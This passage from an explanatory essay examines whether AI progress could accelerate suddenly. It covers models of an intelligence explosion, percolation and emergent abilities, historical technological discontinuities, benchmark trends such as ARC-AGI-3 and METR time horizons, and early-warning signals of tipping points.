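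Tadepalli himself writes that the 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and not the probability of one. He says the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. He considers the main result to be that measuring the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than measuring everything else combined. Cunningham and colleagues also use their model to list figures for AI companies to publish, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

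The models are worth building because writing an equation requires the author to decide whether capability or efficiency is the obstacle, which an argument in words can leave open. Others can then check how much that choice matters. Forecasters who work without an explicit model don't agree more closely than the modellers do. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%.

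The defence works less well for the numbers themselves. The 45% also depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose, and efficiency matters so much partly because its central value happens to be close to the threshold. More importantly, his simulation only varies the inputs to a fixed set of equations, which leave out computing power for experiments, as he acknowledges. If research needs experiments in fixed proportion to thinking, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, a fixed stock of chips would rule out lasting acceleration in nearly all of the 49%.

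## Whether gradual progress can produce a sudden jump

When the feedback loops in AI research cross their threshold, progress starts to accelerate, but capability still rises smoothly. AI could also become far more capable in a single step without feedback. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of an online series on disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes such a jump from an intelligence explosion. According to its summary, Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and Hanson expects neither.

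The essay describes two ways a jump could happen. AI might lack one component that the others need in order to work. For example, a computer simulation of a brain that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Or so few breakthroughs might remain that the last one makes up a large part of the task. Complexity science adds a third way, in which the system changes abruptly after enough similar steps have accumulated.

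### How a network suddenly connects

Physicists call such a change a phase transition. Freezing water is a familiar example, and percolation is one of the easiest to calculate. In percolation, random pairs from a very large set of points are joined one after another. The table shows how many of the points belong to the largest connected cluster.

| Average links per point | Share of points in the largest cluster |
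|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost none |
| 0.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.25 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

The change happens when points have an average of one link each. If you follow links outwards from any point, each point you reach leads, on average, to as many new points as the average number of links. If that number is below one, you soon run out of new points, but if it is above one, you can keep reaching new points through much of the network, as an infection does in an epidemic.

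Even in an infinite network, the largest cluster grows continuously from nothing to a large size, and only its rate of growth changes abruptly. In a finite network, the rate changes gradually too, over a range of roughly N^(−1/3) of the threshold, where N is the number of points. That range is about 10% of the threshold for a thousand points and 1% for a million.

For AI, the points would be things a model has learned, and a link would mean that the model can use two of them together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the idea in this way, and *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) had earlier applied percolation to models of increasing size. A sharp transition would require several things to be true:

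- Important tasks need a large connected group of skills, and smaller groups are of little use.
- No single skill connects to nearly all the others. If reading instructions did, for example, clusters would join through it early and there would be no sharp threshold.
- The number of separate skills is large.
- AI hasn't passed the threshold yet. A model that can already combine most of its skills has the transition behind it.

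The last condition is doubtful for today's models, which routinely combine skills. But there is no agreed way to count a model's skills or the links between them, so nobody can say how far a model is from a threshold.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a small language model and an invented language. The language had ten classes, each with 90 things and 1,800 properties. The model saw only some of the 162,000 possible thing-property pairs in each class and had to work out that the others were also allowed. Percolation theory puts the threshold near √(90 × 1,800), or about 400 pairs. With four times as many properties, the transition should therefore take twice as long to arrive.

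The model's use of properties changed at about the predicted points. It then improved gradually to 30–35% on this test, where memory alone could have given it at most 20%. Its ability to unscramble sentences followed a different rule, and quadrupling the number of properties caused an eightfold delay. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. So percolation predicted about when the model would start to generalise in one carefully designed case, but failed on a closely related task in the same language.

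### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. It used Grace's measure of how many years early an advance came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, so the record came 95 years early. A discontinuity counts as large if the advance came at least 100 years early.

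AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions and examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twelve of these trends had at least one large jump that clearly broke with the past. Ten events caused all of these jumps, and the table lists the six largest.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
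| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | size of ships | about 400 |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Even in this sample, large clear jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend. The two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

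Some of the jumps came from gradual improvement. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a ballistic missile can't cross an ocean unless it travels at thousands of miles an hour, so the first one to succeed was certain to break the record by a huge margin, and anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

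The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the roughly hyperbolic trend in British warships. That hyperbolic curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, yet by many measures no one built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

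### Emergent abilities and pass marks

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. They concluded that these abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that for some of these abilities the jump came from the scoring, because progress looked smooth when models got credit for nearly right answers.

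Three-digit addition shows how a fixed pass mark produces this effect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) retells the example. A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last column assumes that a sum counts as correct only if three digits are right and that errors in different digits are independent.

| Parameters | Sums correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
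|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of correct sums rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size at first, and then by about 19. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so it shows no jump. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If a project has 100 steps and every step must succeed, it succeeds 0.6% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and 90% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable.

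Partial credit can be misleading, and it doesn't remove every jump. Lubana and colleagues point out that if answers to 10 + 11 are scored by the number of wrong digits, 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer. They also cite studies in which continuous measures improved suddenly just as a model learned something new.

Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" itself. In complexity science, it means that a system organises itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers can predict the flow of water, for example, without following each molecule. They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

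- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change of phase
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new basic elements for encoding regularities
- the ability to use what it learned for one task on another.

A sudden rise in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. For example, a computer program may fail until somebody adds the final loop and then work perfectly, without any emergence. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence for emergent abilities in language models provocative but incomplete, because researchers mostly measure what models do and know little about how the models' internal organisation changes.

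For forecasting, the cause of a jump matters more than what the jump is called. If a pass mark causes it, forecasters can predict it by measuring the reliability of each step. If the model reorganises internally, its earlier scores may be a poor guide to later ones. The practical effect can be sudden in both cases. A company gains little from an AI researcher that completes 0.6% of its projects and a great deal from one that completes 90%, even if reliability improved smoothly between the two. Automating the last human task in a research project has a similar effect.

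### One test compared with many

The clearest recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, using the standard software that the foundation considers fair for comparing models.

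Epoch's Capabilities Index rose at its usual pace between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI page, gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists that model's score as 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier.

Percentages make the rise on ARC-AGI-3 look more sudden than it was, because near zero, even a large improvement adds few points. Dividing the score by the share of points the model missed gives its odds, which roughly tripled each month between March and July and rose at nearly the same rate from July to September. Three results from two companies can't establish a trend, but they show no sudden break. The test is also too new to have an earlier trend from which to measure a jump.

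On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. Measured in odds, changing the software improved the score more than the previous six months of progress had. The exact comparison means little, because a few errors can greatly change odds near 100%. But a company can change the software around a model much faster than it can train a new one, so some abilities may appear without any new training.

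An index of many tests can rise smoothly even if every test jumps. Suppose there are 100 tests, and each month AI goes from 0 to 100% on one of them. The average rises by one point a month. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that smooth totals can hide discrete abilities. So the steady index is good evidence that AI didn't improve suddenly at everything in 2026, but weak evidence about any one ability. If AI next gained the ability to run a research project without help, the index might barely show it.

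The index also shows why AI Impacts' definition is a poor fit for AI. Ten years of progress at the present rate would be 150 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41. A 41-point jump in a single day would be astonishing, but it would fall short of the definition because it equals less than three years of progress.

The public may see jumps even if progress inside AI companies is smooth, because new abilities arrive with each release. Ord warns that AI improving AI could make the jumps between releases much larger. Society would then have no chance to learn from the harm that models of intermediate ability cause.

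### Why METR's trend is hard to read

METR's time horizon combines many pass marks into one measure, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 29 months later. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024, so progress sped up, as it did on Epoch's index.

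The measure has now almost reached its limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested had already reached at least 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR cannot tell how long its horizon is. A model with a horizon of 30 hours might look much the same as one with a horizon of 300, so METR could miss a real jump.

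The recent growth rate is uncertain too. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80% success. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 17-fold at a doubling time of 89 days.

### Looking for warning signs

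Some systems recover more and more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, because the forces that keep them stable get weaker. Suppose a disturbance x fades according to

dx/dt = −κx

The recovery time is proportional to 1/κ. If random shocks keep arriving, the variance is also proportional to 1/κ, and the correlation between one day and the next is e^(−κ) when κ is measured per day. If κ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, recovery takes five times as long, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Researchers can therefore look for an approaching tipping point without knowing what drives it.

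Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, tried this on the British market for used electric cars. They measured electric cars' daily share of advert views on a car-selling website from 2018 to 2023. Interest rose briefly after events such as a jump in fuel prices. It took more than six times as long to subside after the June 2022 event as after the November 2020 one, and both correlation and variance rose over the period. CIR Magazine's *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs* describes a later study that found the markets for fossil-fuel cars in Europe and China were becoming less resilient.

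The comparison of recovery times uses only five events. Boulton and colleagues also acknowledge that correlation and variance can rise for other reasons, and that the large spikes in their data violate the usual assumption of random noise.

In AI development, recovery could be measured by how quickly a one-off gain in research productivity fades. In Burtsev's model, a reproduction number of 0.5 leaves only 6% of a small gain after four development cycles, while 0.9 leaves 66%. An AI company could give some teams a better research tool and track how long the extra progress lasts.

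Getting enough data would be difficult. Boulton and colleagues calculated each correlation from two years of daily figures, but two years contain only eight three-month training cycles. AI progress also has no resting state, so researchers would have to choose a trend and measure departures from it while chips and spending kept changing. The method can't be used to predict a jump that happens when steady progress meets a fixed requirement, because nothing becomes less stable in that case.

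There seems to be no published study of this kind on AI development as a whole. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the training of single models. A small network may memorise its examples and then, much later, suddenly learn to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) treats grokking as a phase transition and proposes a quantity that signals the change.

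Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tests a signal based on how much the result of training depends on the order of two batches of data, rather than on recovery time. On a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 runs made a sudden jump in performance, and the signal rose beforehand in 11 of them. On a task about nested brackets, the signal rose before the jump in all 15 runs.

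Only one run on each task failed to make the jump, so the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. In slow runs, the signal appeared after 3–10% of the training, which is too early to tell when the jump will come. Xu's formula for the length of the warning also fails for runs on the command task longer than about 40,000 training steps, because it places the warning before the start of training. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

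The networks had at most about 1.5 million parameters. Xu could test whether the signal was reliable by training them repeatedly, but a warning sign for AI development as a whole would have to work the first time.
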